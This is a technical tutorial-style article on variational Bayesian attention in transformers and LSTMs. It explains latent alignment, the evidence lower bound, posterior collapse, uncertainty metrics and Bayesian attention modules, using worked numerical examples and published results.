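# Variational Bayesian attention in transformers: uncertainty and interpretability

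## Attention, uncertainty and variational inference explained

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, into vectors and combines those vectors with one another through an operation called attention. Almost all current large language models are transformers. In a standard transformer, the input and the trained parameters determine every internal value exactly. Variational Bayesian attention is a family of methods that replace some of these exact values with probability distributions learned during training. Proponents hope the distributions will make it easier to tell when the network's output is likely to be wrong and to understand how the network works, although researchers dispute how far attention explains a model's output even in standard transformers. Most of the statistical methods are older than the transformer and come from work on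 models of images and text.

### One attention step by hand

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. That vector, and every updated version of it at later layers, is the token's embedding. The base model introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) uses embeddings with 512 components. An attention layer multiplies each embedding by learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares one position's query with the keys of all positions to determine how much of each position's value goes into the result.

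Take the phrase "the river bank", with invented vectors, and compute the step for "bank". Let its query be (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Position | Key | Query · key | Attention score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |

The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the number of components, here 2. Without the division, Vaswani and colleagues suspected, long vectors would give such large scores that training signals would almost vanish. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score (1, 7.39 and 2.72) and divides by the total, 11.11, which gives attention weights that are positive and sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

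0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) = (0.755, 0.335)

The new vector for "bank" draws mostly on "river". Each layer of the base model runs eight such computations, called heads, in parallel. The encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, has six layers. In translation, the queries can also come from the sentence being generated, while the keys and values come from the source sentence.

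A transformer computes the same numbers each time it is given the same phrase. It produces probabilities only at the end, where a softmax turns the final vector into a distribution over possible next tokens or class labels. *Bayesian Attention Modules* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the output layer as the only source of randomness in such a model. Training is a partial exception, because Vaswani and colleagues used dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, but practitioners normally switch it off afterwards.

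### Latent variables, priors and posteriors

Suppose instead that the layer draws on exactly one of the three positions, and the training data do not record which. The position is now a latent variable, z, an unobserved quantity in the model. The attention weights can serve as its prior, the distribution over z before the output word y is known. Suppose also that y has probability 0.6 if the layer draws on "bank" and 0.1 if it draws on either of the other two. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.009, 0.0665 and 0.147, and divides by their sum, 0.2225. The result is the posterior, the distribution over z once y is known: 0.04 for "the", 0.30 for "river" and 0.66 for "bank". The sum is the probability of the observed word averaged over z, also called the evidence, p(y).

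Three terms are easy to add up, but a twenty-token sentence in the six-layer, eight-head encoder involves 960 such choices, each among twenty positions. Because later layers depend on earlier ones, the exact sum has 20⁹⁶⁰ terms, one for each combination of choices. When the latent variable is continuous, the sum becomes an integral, and Kingma and Welling (2013) point out in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* that even one nonlinear hidden layer can make that integral intractable. The evidence is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so without it the exact posterior can't be computed.

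### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution q(z) and adjusts q until it lies as close to the posterior as its form permits. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z)],

where E_q means the average over draws of z from q. It is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it changes if q and p swap places.

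Computing the divergence from q to the unknown posterior looks circular. A rearrangement gets round the problem. Since p(y, z) = p(z | y) p(y), for any q:

log p(y) = E_q[log p(y, z) − log p(z | y)]

log p(y) = E_q[log p(y, z) − log q(z)] + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | y))

The second line only subtracts and adds log q(z). Its last term cannot be negative, so the term before it can never exceed log p(y). That term is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and it contains no posterior. Splitting p(y, z) into p(y | z) p(z) gives the form in common use:

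ELBO = E_q[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

In a transformer, all these distributions may also depend on the input, which the formulas omit. The expected log-likelihood is higher when q gives more probability to values of z that make the observed output probable. The KL term penalizes q for moving away from the prior.

In the three-position example, the true log evidence is −1.50, using natural logarithms. If q equals the prior, the KL term is zero and the ELBO is −1.86. If q equals the posterior, the expected log-likelihood rises to −1.12, the KL term is 0.38, and the ELBO reaches its maximum of −1.50. Training raises the ELBO by adjusting the model's parameters and q together.

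Classical variational inference fits a separate q for each training example. Amortised inference, as *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) describes it, trains one shared function that takes an example and returns the parameters of its q. Kingma and Welling's variational autoencoder uses one neural network, the encoder, for this function and another, the decoder, for p(y | z). Amortisation avoids a separate fit for each example but can make q less accurate. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) distinguishes two sources of error in q: the approximation gap arises because the chosen family (Gaussians, say) cannot match the true posterior, and the amortisation gap arises because the shared function does not find the best member of the family for a given example.

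### Gradients through a random draw

Neural networks learn by gradients: for each parameter, training needs to know how a small change would alter the objective. A random draw breaks the chain of derivatives. Kingma and Welling's answer was reparameterisation. To draw z from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, draw noise ε from a standard Gaussian and set

z = μ + σε.

If μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and ε = −1.2, then z = μ + σε = 1.4. The noise ε does not depend on μ or σ, so z can be differentiated as usual, giving 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per example was enough when each training step averaged over about 100 examples. For Gaussians, the KL term has an exact formula and needs no sampling.

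A choice of one position out of three has no such smooth form. The usual fallback is the score-function gradient, often under the name REINFORCE:

∇E_q[f(z)] = E_q[f(z) ∇log q(z)]

The score-function estimator needs only the value of f at each draw, not its slope, so it works for discrete choices, but it is very noisy. Suppose z is Gaussian with variance 1 and f(z) = z, so the true gradient with respect to μ is 1. Reparameterisation gives exactly 1 on every draw. The score-function estimate, z(z − μ), also averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 10 when μ = 10. Fan and colleagues blame this kind of variance for the difficulty of training attention that picks single positions.

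The Dirichlet distribution seems well suited to attention weights because it produces random sets of non-negative shares that sum to one, but papers disagree about whether it can be reparameterised. Kingma and Welling list it as reparameterisable, whereas Fan and colleagues say it is not. Kingma and Welling build a Dirichlet draw from gamma variables, and each gamma variable from a sum of exponential ones. This construction works only when the gamma's shape parameter is a whole number, and a parameter restricted to whole numbers has no gradient, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

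### Posterior collapse

The KL term pulls the approximate posterior q towards the prior. Sometimes q ends up equal to the prior for every example, so a draw of z carries no information about the example. This long-standing problem, called posterior collapse, remains unresolved. *λ-VAE* (2026) still treats it as a well-documented failure that may be partial or complete.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, encountered posterior collapse in a variational autoencoder that encoded a whole sentence as one latent vector. Its decoder generated each word from the latent vector and the preceding words. Most training runs ended with a KL term of zero, because the preceding words alone predicted the next one well. Bowman and colleagues combined two remedies. KL annealing gives the KL term a weight of zero at the start of training and gradually raises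 it to one. Word dropout hides some of the preceding words from the decoder. On the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus, the model with both remedies had a negative log-likelihood of 101 (lower is better), of which the KL term made up 2, against 100 for an ordinary language model, so it used the latent variable but did not predict better. When the decoders saw no preceding words, the variational autoencoder scored 125, with a KL term of 15, against 135 for the language model. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) notes that annealing alone often fails to prevent collapse in text models.

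Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that the exact posterior collapses to the prior if and only if the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of z. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so it can equal the prior only if the likelihood is constant in z. A better approximation or optimiser therefore cannot prevent collapse in such a model. Wang and colleagues also note that q can collapse when its form is too restrictive, even if the exact posterior does not.

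In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an approximate threshold for the Gaussian case, where collapse sets in once the decoder's noise variance exceeds the variance of the data along their most variable direction. In their synthetic test, the predicted threshold was 1, and the KL term reached zero at about that point. The formula does not carry over directly to a transformer that outputs probabilities over tokens, because such a model has no equivalent noise variance.

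A transformer usually predicts well without random attention, much as Bowman's decoder did without its latent vector, so accuracy alone cannot show whether the latent variable carries any information. The size of the KL term helps, but if the prior depends on the input, a latent variable can match its prior and still carry information about that input.

### Where a distribution can go

Four quantities in the worked example could have a distribution. The first is the parameters, such as the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. The second is the attention weights (0.090, 0.665 and 0.245), treated either as a random choice of a single position or as random shares that sum to one. The third is the attention output, (0.755, 0.335), which can be random without placing a distribution over the weights. The fourth is the embeddings or other hidden states (the vectors that pass between layers),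 modeled either one by one with Gaussians or as a whole set with a Dirichlet process, a distribution over mixtures with no preset number of components.

The meaning of the uncertainty depends on which variables are given a distribution. The model uses the same posterior over parameters for every input, and this posterior generally narrows as training data accumulate. A distribution over attention weights or embeddings is specific to one input. The ELBO has no term that widens this distribution on inputs unlike the training data, so whether it widens there has to be tested experimentally.

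### Two kinds of uncertainty and the usual baselines

Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data and shrinks with more, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and which more data does not reduce. They studied the labelling of every pixel in street photographs, where noise means imperfect sensors. The nearest equivalent in language is ambiguity, because a sentence with two valid translations will still have two after any amount of training.

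Monte Carlo dropout is a standard baseline for estimating uncertainty. It leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network several times, averages the predictions and uses their spread to estimate uncertainty. This can be interpreted as variational inference, with each random dropout pattern treated as a draw from an approximate posterior over the parameters. The method needs only one training run and no new architecture, but in practice the approximation covers only part of the network. Mukhoti and Gal used dropout in four places because applying it after every layer made training prohibitively slow.

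The other common baseline is the deep ensemble, a group of networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting points. The user averages their predictions and uses the disagreement among them to measure epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs.

Two quantities computed from repeated predictions help separate the kinds of uncertainty. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction and covers both kinds together. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It measures how much the predictions disagree, and Mukhoti and Gal use it as the epistemic part. Suppose two passes each give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to two classes. The predictive entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes, and the mutual information is zero because both passes give the same probabilities.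 If one pass gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives the reverse, the averaged prediction and its entropy are unchanged, but the mutual information is 0.64. The epistemic reading assumes that the passes differ in their parameters. If they differ only in randomly drawn attention weights, the formula still measures disagreement, but it is less clear that more data would remove it.

### Measures of uncertainty

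Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, averaged over test cases. A probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 and a probability of 0.01 scores −4.61, so confident errors are penalized heavily. The score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it is hard to tell which of them improved when the score does. Comparisons also need care when one model has latent variables. Bowman and colleagues could report only a lower bound for their latent-variable model but the exact value for the model they compared it with, which may have put theirs at a disadvantage.

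Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, and the expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on it. One groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80, and makes 40 more at 0.60 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. Then

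ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores aren't useful. For example, a model that guesses at random between two equally common classes, always with confidence 0.5, has an ECE of about zero. Mukhoti and Gal also object that temperature scaling, which rescales scores after training, can make an ordinary network and a Bayesian one equally well calibrated. An improvement in ECE is therefore weak evidence for a Bayesian layer unless the comparison includes a rescaled ordinary network.

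Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a model's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. The experimenter mixes ordinary test inputs with inputs from another source, such as medical abstracts for a model trained on news, and ranks them all by uncertainty. A common score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input ranks above a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the ordinary ones.

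Mukhoti and Gal introduced PAvPU, short for "patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty", and applied it to small patches of an image. It counts a prediction as certain if its uncertainty falls below a threshold, and reports the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 are accurate and certain, 10 accurate and uncertain, 12 inaccurate and certain, and 18 inaccurate and uncertain. PAvPU is then (60 + 18) / 100 = 0.78. A related measure, the probability that an answer is accurate given that it is certain, is 60 / (60 + 12), or about 0.83.

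Fan and colleagues applied PAvPU to questions about images. They count an answer as certain if a t-test on repeated draws finds a significant difference between the probabilities of the two leading answers. More draws make a significant result more likely, so the measure depends partly on a setting unrelated to the model. PAvPU also penalizes answers that are accurate but uncertain, although Mukhoti and Gal themselves accept that an uncertain model may well be right. The more serious weakness is that PAvPU depends on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always certain scores 0.90, higher than the model in the example, even though its uncertainty carries no information. *Segmentation Re-thinking Uncertainty Estimation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) proposes a supplementary metric to correct this.

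## Translation models that treat word alignment as a hidden variable

Word alignment means matching each word of a translation with the source word it came from. Statistical translation systems of the 1990s treated alignment as a latent variable and summed over possible alignments. Neural attention replaced that sum with a weighted average, which required less computation and no explicit model of alignment. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, made alignment a latent variable again and trained the model with a variational bound. Later work on random attention weights uses their formulation as a reference point.

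Deng and colleagues used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) rather than transformers. An LSTM is an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running state forward. Their models take a single attention step for each output word. The transformer was about a year old when the paper appeared, and they left it for future work.

### The generative model

One LSTM turns the source sentence into a vector for each position. Another summarises the target words so far in a query. For each new word, a small network compares the query with every source vector to produce the attention weights, which serve as the prior over z, here the source position behind the next target word. The model assumes that nature draws one position from this prior and then draws the target word y from an output network, which receives only the query and the vector at that position. The probability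 of the next word is then a sum over positions:

p(y) = Σᵢ p(z = i) p(y | z = i)

Every term also depends on the source sentence and the earlier target words.

The sum stays manageable because the decoder carries forward the weighted average of the source vectors when it moves on to the next word, not the vector at the drawn position, so each z affects only its own target word. A twenty-word translation of a twenty-word sentence then needs 20 × 20 = 400 evaluations of the output network. If each choice influenced all the later ones, the sum would have 20²⁰ terms. The 400 evaluations are still 20 times as many as ordinary attention needs, and each ends in a softmax over about 14,000 tokens.

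### Averaging before or after the output network

Ordinary attention, which this literature calls soft attention, averages the source vectors first and runs the output network once on that average. Marginalising over the alignment z means running the network on each source vector and averaging the resulting probabilities.

Suppose that two source words have attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the output network chooses between two target words. Its logit (log-odds) for the correct word is +4 given the first source word and −4 given the second, which correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018. If the output network is a single linear layer with a softmax, averaging the vectors is the same as averaging the logits:

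Soft attention: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−4) = 0.8, a probability of 0.69

Marginalisation: 0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.60

Posterior on the first source word, once the correct word is known: 0.6 × 0.982 / 0.596 = 0.99

The gap grows with the size of the logits. At +40 and −40, soft attention gives the correct word a probability of 0.9997, while marginalisation still gives 0.60, because the prior leaves a 40% chance that the second source word is relevant. Soft attention can therefore turn an uncertain alignment into a confident prediction. Deng and colleagues prove that the difference between the two probabilities cannot exceed the maximum curvature of the output function, and that it is zero when one position has all the weight. With logits of ±40, the output function is so steep that the bound is too loose to exclude any possible difference.

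In practice the two models are closer than the example suggests, at least in one direction. Deng and colleagues trained a translation model with soft attention, then tested it with marginalisation over its highest-weighted positions. It performed only slightly worse, which they take as a sign that soft attention may be approximating a latent alignment model. But a model trained by marginalisation did badly when tested with soft attention.

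### Hard attention and its bound

Hard attention keeps the latent variable but trains it more crudely. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) introduced the current form for image captions, where z is the image location used to generate each word. Its objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood that averages log p(y | z) over the prior instead of taking the log of the average p(y | z). Training samples a location and updates the model with REINFORCE, the score-function gradient, using the caption's log-likelihood as the reward. To stabilize training, the method uses the location's expected value instead of a sample for a random half of the images, which amounts to soft attention.

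This bound can be very loose. In the two-word example it equals 0.6 × log 0.982 + 0.4 × log 0.018 = −1.62, against a true log-likelihood of −0.52. Training then proceeds as if the model had given the correct word a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.60. The bound is also linear in the attention weights, so for any fixed output network it is highest when all the weight is on a single position, even if the alignment is uncertain.

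An experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that the bound hurts hard attention more than the noisy gradients that Fan and colleagues blame. They trained hard attention on German–English translation twice, once with random draws and once by computing the average over all positions exactly, which removes the sampling noise. The exact version scored 31.40 BLEU and the sampled one 31.00, while soft attention scored 32.77. (BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.) Sampling noise might lower the score more without the variance reduction that Deng and colleagues used.

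Hard attention beat soft attention in the original captioning work, but soft attention did better in later comparisons. When Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger captioning network, hard attention got a BLEU score of 26.5 and soft attention got 32.2. Shankar, Garg and Sarawagi (2018), in *Surprisingly Easy Hard-Attention for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, found that hard attention did worse than soft attention on all five of their translation tasks.

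### An inference network that reads the translation

Deng and colleagues tighten the bound by drawing z from a learned distribution q instead of the prior. The objective is then the ELBO, with the attention weights as the prior. Hard attention is the special case where q equals the prior, which gives a bound of −1.62 in the example. When q equals the posterior, the bound reaches the true value of −0.52.

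An inference network computes q. It runs its own LSTMs over the source sentence and the complete translation, including the word the model is about to predict and the words after it. For each target position, it scores every source position and normalises the scores. The KL term also trains the prior, because it favours attention weights close to the alignments that q infers from the full translation. At test time there is no translation, so the model drops the inference network and sums over source positions under the prior.

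The KL term is a short sum over positions. For the expected log-likelihood there are two options. Enumeration evaluates the output network at every position and weights the results by q, which gives an exact gradient at the full cost. Sampling draws one position from q and uses REINFORCE, with a baseline B to reduce the noise:

(log p(y | z) − B) ∇log q(z)

Deng and colleagues set the baseline B to the log-probability that soft attention gives to the correct word, which takes one more pass through the output network. In the example, B is −0.37. Drawing the first source word gives −0.02, which is 0.35 above the baseline, so the update makes that draw more likely. Drawing the second gives −4.02, which is 3.65 below the baseline, so the update makes that draw less likely. Without the baseline, both values are negative, and a single draw of the first source word would lower the probability of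 the correct alignment. Only the average update over many draws would raise it. The baseline doesn't change that average because it doesn't depend on the draw.

Deng and colleagues found that the model did not train adequately without the baseline, so the method still relies on soft attention. The choice of REINFORCE matters less, since reweighted wake-sleep, an older method for training random attention, performed nearly as well with five draws per step. So did Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the discrete draw with a smooth approximation.

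### The Dirichlet version

The "relaxed" variant lets z be a random set of shares over all source positions, with Dirichlet distributions for both the prior and q. The output network receives the corresponding mixture of source vectors. This looks more like soft attention, but the shares are random. There are infinitely many possible sets of shares, so the model can't enumerate them and has to sample at test time too.

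Deng and colleagues draw Dirichlet samples by rejection and obtain the gradient by implicit differentiation, because the inverse distribution function has no closed form. Training from random parameters converged to a uniform Dirichlet, so they first trained the model on the bound for hard attention and then added the inference network. The Dirichlet variant still came last in the translation experiments. They blame the KL term, which made it hard to reach distributions concentrated on a few positions, and two other continuous distributions did not solve the problem. Fan and colleagues blame noisy gradients instead. Their Bayesian attention modules later scored 33.81 BLEU, slightly higher than every model in Deng and colleagues' paper.

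### Results on translation and image questions

The main test was the IWSLT 2014 German–English task, a small corpus with about 160,000 training sentence pairs. All the translation models had the same architecture and number of parameters, apart from the inference network. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. The last column gives the average entropy of the attention weights, which is zero when one position has all the weight.

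| Training method | Perplexity | BLEU | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.24 |
| Exact marginalisation | 6.34 | 33.29 | 0.82 |
| Hard attention, enumeration | 7.37 | 31.40 | 0.05 |
| Hard attention, sampling | 7.38 | 31.00 | 0.07 |
| Variational, enumeration | 6.08 | 33.68 | 0.54 |
| Variational, sampling | 6.17 | 33.30 | 0.52 |
| Variational, relaxed (Dirichlet) | 7.58 | 30.05 | 2.02 |

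Hard attention has near-zero entropy, as its linear bound would suggest. The variational models' entropy falls between that of hard and soft attention. They also improve perplexity substantially, with the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rising from 0.139 with soft attention to 0.164 with enumeration. This means the predictive distribution is better, but Deng and colleagues did not test calibration or whether the model became less certain on unfamiliar sentences.

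Oddly, training on a lower bound scored 0.39 BLEU higher than training on the exact likelihood. Deng and colleagues suggest that the inference network gives the prior a better training signal because it reads the whole translation. This is plausible, but they report only one score per model, with no spread over repeated runs, and a difference this small could be chance. The advantage over soft attention is better supported because it recurred on a larger English–German corpus, where the score rose from 24.10 to 24.98.

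It is less clear that the gain comes from modelling alignment. It could also come from averaging several softmax outputs, which can represent distributions that a single softmax cannot. Shankar and colleagues tested this explanation with a simpler model that sums over the six highest-weighted positions and needs no inference network. It beat soft attention by 0.8 to 1.7 BLEU on their five tasks and took only 20–30% longer to train. They then restricted the trained model to one position at test time, which leaves a single softmax. On German–English the score fell from 29.0 to 28.4, still above soft attention's 27.7, so the mixture accounts for only part of the gain. The experiments also weaken the practical case for variational training, since summing over a few positions brought a similar improvement.

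On questions about images, z chooses one of up to 36 regions marked by an object detector, and the inference network also receives the answer. Soft attention had a negative log-likelihood of 1.76 and an accuracy score of 58.93. Exact marginalisation improved these to 1.69 and 60.33. Variational training with enumeration also reached 1.69 but was less accurate than soft attention, at 58.44, and with sampling its accuracy was only 57.52. The variational method therefore has a clear advantage only in translation. Deng and colleagues also had to design the inference network around the structure of the image task, and they list the method's dependence on a good posterior estimate as a limitation.

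### Alignment before and after the word is known

The paper's evidence on interpretation consists of alignment plots for a few German–English sentences. The prior and q often agree. Where they differ, q's alignments tend to look better. For example, q links "turning" to *verwandelt*, which the prior gets wrong because the word order differs. Both misalign the "-ial" in "territorial". Attention weights must sum to one even when an English word has no counterpart in the German, and in another sentence both soft attention and the variational prior align one such word, "orientation", to a comma.

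A reviewer of the paper for NIPS (2018) thought these plots gave only limited support to the claim of better interpretability, and recalled that hard attention can produce less interpretable alignments even when it predicts better. Lower entropy makes a plot easier to read without making it more accurate.

Later work on transformers measured how much alignment improves when attention is read after the output word is known. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that ordinary attention aligns badly because its weights are computed before the output word is chosen. The weights are therefore the same for any two candidate words, even if those words translate different source words. Chen and colleagues read the attention of an unmodified trained transformer one step later, when the chosen word has become the decoder's input.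 On German–English, this reduced the alignment error rate against human annotations from 33.3% to 20.9%. The result depends on choosing the right layer, because averaging the later attention over all layers gave an error rate of 54.7%.

Chatterjee, Sarawagi and Jyothi (2022), in *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding*, made a cleaner comparison by adding a small alignment module to a transformer and training it with and without the output word as an input. Including the word lowered the error rate in all ten translation directions, by between 4.0 and 11.5 points. Neither method applies Bayes' rule to a latent variable, but alignments improved considerably in both once they could depend on the output.

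A posterior alignment explains an output that is already known. In the two-word example, the model's alignment probability is split 60 to 40 between the source words before the prediction, and a user deciding whether to trust the next word would want to know that split. After the prediction, the posterior puts 0.99 on the first source word. If the model had produced the wrong word, the posterior would have put 0.97 on the second. Because the posterior is sharp in both cases, its sharpness does not indicate that the translation is right.

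There is also some doubt about what q explains. Each z affects only its own target word, so later words add nothing to the exact posterior, but the inference network still takes them as input. The plots show q, and where it differs from the exact posterior, they reflect what the inference network has learned about the two languages rather than how the translation model produced its word. Even the exact posterior identifies a vector rather than a word, and Shankar and colleagues point out that the vector at one position also carries information about its neighbours.

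A translation system can use posterior alignments during generation if it has a candidate word to condition on. Shankar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Posterior Attention Models for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, pass each finished word's alignment posterior to the next step and report better translations and alignments. Chatterjee and colleagues use posterior alignments to decide where to place a required technical term in the sentence.

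Moving the latent variable into a transformer is harder. Bahar, Makarov and Ney (2020), in *Investigation of Transformer-based Latent Attention Models for Neural Machine Translation*, give each target word one alignment variable and use the last decoder layer's attention, averaged over its heads, as the prior. They then sum over the six most probable positions. They report slightly better translations and more focused alignments, but every other attention layer stays deterministic. Deng and colleagues estimated that the best translation models of 2018 made the equivalent of 150 attention queries per word. If each query were a latent choice that influenced the next, prediction would again require summing over combinations of choices.

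## Random attention weights trained by ordinary backpropagation

Continuous random attention weights avoid the sum over combinations of choices if a single draw per training step gives a good enough gradient. The Dirichlet weights used in 2018 trained poorly. In the Bayesian attention modules of Fan and colleagues, the model draws positive variables from simpler distributions and divides each by their total, so ordinary backpropagation can train those distributions along with the rest of the network.

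### Gaussian noise on the attention output

The Gaussian is the easiest distribution to reparameterise. *Variational Attention for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Bahuleyan, Mou and colleagues, 2017) uses it in LSTM models that generate questions and dialogue. These models already had a latent vector for the whole source sentence. Ordinary attention also gives the decoder exact information about the source, so the decoder can do without the latent vector, and training then shrinks the vector's KL term towards zero. Bahuleyan and colleagues call this form of posterior collapse "bypassing".

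Bahuleyan and colleagues addressed this by making the attention output random as well. The usual weighted sum is the mean of a Gaussian, and a small network computes the standard deviations from that sum. The prior is centred either at zero or at the average of the source vectors. In question generation, the second prior raised the share of distinct words in sampled questions from 13.2% to 16.2%, while BLEU fell from 5.08 to 4.96. Six raters found the questions about equally fluent. Bahuleyan and colleagues were aiming for variety and did not test whether the noise was larger where the model was wrong.

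This method keeps the attention weights exact and makes only their weighted sum random, so Fan and colleagues aren't quite right to describe it as drawing the weights themselves from a Gaussian. Gaussian weights can be negative and need not sum to one, and when Fan and colleagues tried them in an image-captioning model, training easily broke down into undefined values. That failure isn't evidence against Gaussian noise on the output, which trained without such trouble.

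### Positive variables divided by their total

For a position with attention score s, the lognormal version of a Bayesian attention module draws ε from a standard Gaussian and computes

S = exp(s + σε − σ²/2).

It does this with fresh noise for every position, then divides each S by the total. The results are positive and sum to one, so they can replace the softmax weights. The term −σ²/2 keeps the mean of S at exp(s), which the softmax would have used. As with the Gaussian, gradients pass through the draw.

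The Weibull version draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

S = exp(s) × (−log(1 − u))^(1/k) / Γ(1 + 1/k),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The mean is again exp(s), and a larger k means less noise. As σ goes to zero or k to infinity, both versions turn into ordinary soft attention.

For example, the softmax gives two positions with scores ln 3 and 0 weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If σ = 1 and the noise is 0.5 for the first position and 1.0 for the second, then S is 3.00 and 1.65, and the weights become 0.65 and 0.35. Over many draws, the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights is Gaussian with mean ln 3 = 1.10 and standard deviation √2 = 1.41. The first weight lies between about 0.16 and 0.98 in 95% of draws. In about 22% of draws it falls below one half, and the model attends mainly to the lower-scoring position.

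At test time, Fan and colleagues replace each S with its mean to get a single prediction. The mean is exp(s), so this gives the ordinary softmax, and the prediction comes from a standard transformer that was trained with noise. Using the mean only approximates an average over draws. In the example, it gives a first weight of 0.75, while the average over draws is about 0.69. To estimate uncertainty, they run the network repeatedly with fresh draws and look at how the predictions vary.

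### A KL term before normalisation

The normalised weights often have no closed-form density, so Fan and colleagues compute the ELBO's KL term on the unnormalised variables S. They use a lognormal prior when the approximate posterior q is lognormal and a gamma prior when q is Weibull. The KL term has an exact formula in both cases.

In a model with several layers, each layer's attention scores depend on the weights sampled in earlier layers. The KL divergence across all layers therefore has no exact formula, but each layer's divergence can be computed exactly once the earlier weights are sampled. Training samples the layers in order and adds up these divergences. When Fan and colleagues instead estimated the KL term entirely from samples, training became very unstable and often failed.

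The KL term is computed on S before normalisation, so doubling every S changes the KL term even though the attention weights stay the same. The objective therefore penalises differences that cannot affect the output. It is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but it can't be tighter than a bound computed on the attention weights.

The prior is "contextual" because it depends on the input, but only through the keys. A small network turns each key into one number, and a softmax over positions turns these numbers into shares α, which are the same for every query. In image captioning, the prior represents how much each region is likely to matter, judged before the caption begins. The query for each new word then shifts attention from this prior.

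The effect on the scores is easiest to see in the Weibull version. With the gamma prior's rate β set by hand, the only parts of the KL term that depend on a score s are

β exp(s) − αs.

This expression is lowest when exp(s) = α/β, so it pulls the attention weights towards the prior shares α. Because it does not contain k, the pull is equally strong whether the noise is large or almost absent, and a model can benefit from the prior without any meaningful randomness. The total KL term also cannot reach zero, because a Weibull and a gamma distribution coincide only when k and α are both 1, and shares among several positions are below 1. Its size is therefore a poor guide to whether the random weights carry information.

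Fan and colleagues also use KL annealing. Their algorithm multiplies the step count by a rate and applies the logistic function to get the weight on the KL term. The weight starts at 0.5 and, with the rate of 0.2 they used for visual question answering, passes 0.98 by step 20, so the KL term is close to full strength almost from the beginning. They skipped annealing when they fine-tuned a pretrained model.

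Unlike the inference network of the 2018 translation models, q does not use the word or label being predicted. It depends on the queries and keys, which in text generation reflect only the output so far. This removes the need for a separate network and makes q available at test time. However, q cannot become sharper once the answer is known, so it cannot provide the improved alignments that come from working back from a known translation.

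Bayesian attention modules slow training in measured tests, although Fan and colleagues call the extra computation negligible compared with that of attention itself. *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same group, reports times for training steps on ALBERT, a compact pretrained text encoder. Ordinary attention took 0.26 seconds per step and Bayesian attention modules took 0.35, about a third longer, with no visible change in the number of parameters. On the LSTM translation model, the times were 0.08 and 0.10 seconds. The 2018 variational models were slower, at 0.12 to 0.15 seconds, and had 64 million parameters instead of 42 million.

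### A noise level that ignores the input

Fan and colleagues set σ and k by hand for the whole network. Within a layer, the log-ratio of two attention weights therefore has the same noise for every input, whether familiar or nonsense. If σ = 1, the standard deviation of that noise is 1.41.

The weights themselves vary by different amounts because the normalisation compresses noise near 0 and 1. With σ = 1, draws mostly stay between 0.984 and 0.9999 when the softmax weight is 0.999, but range from 0.06 to 0.94 when it is 0.5. This spread depends only on the scores and σ, so anyone who has the ordinary attention weights can calculate it without sampling.

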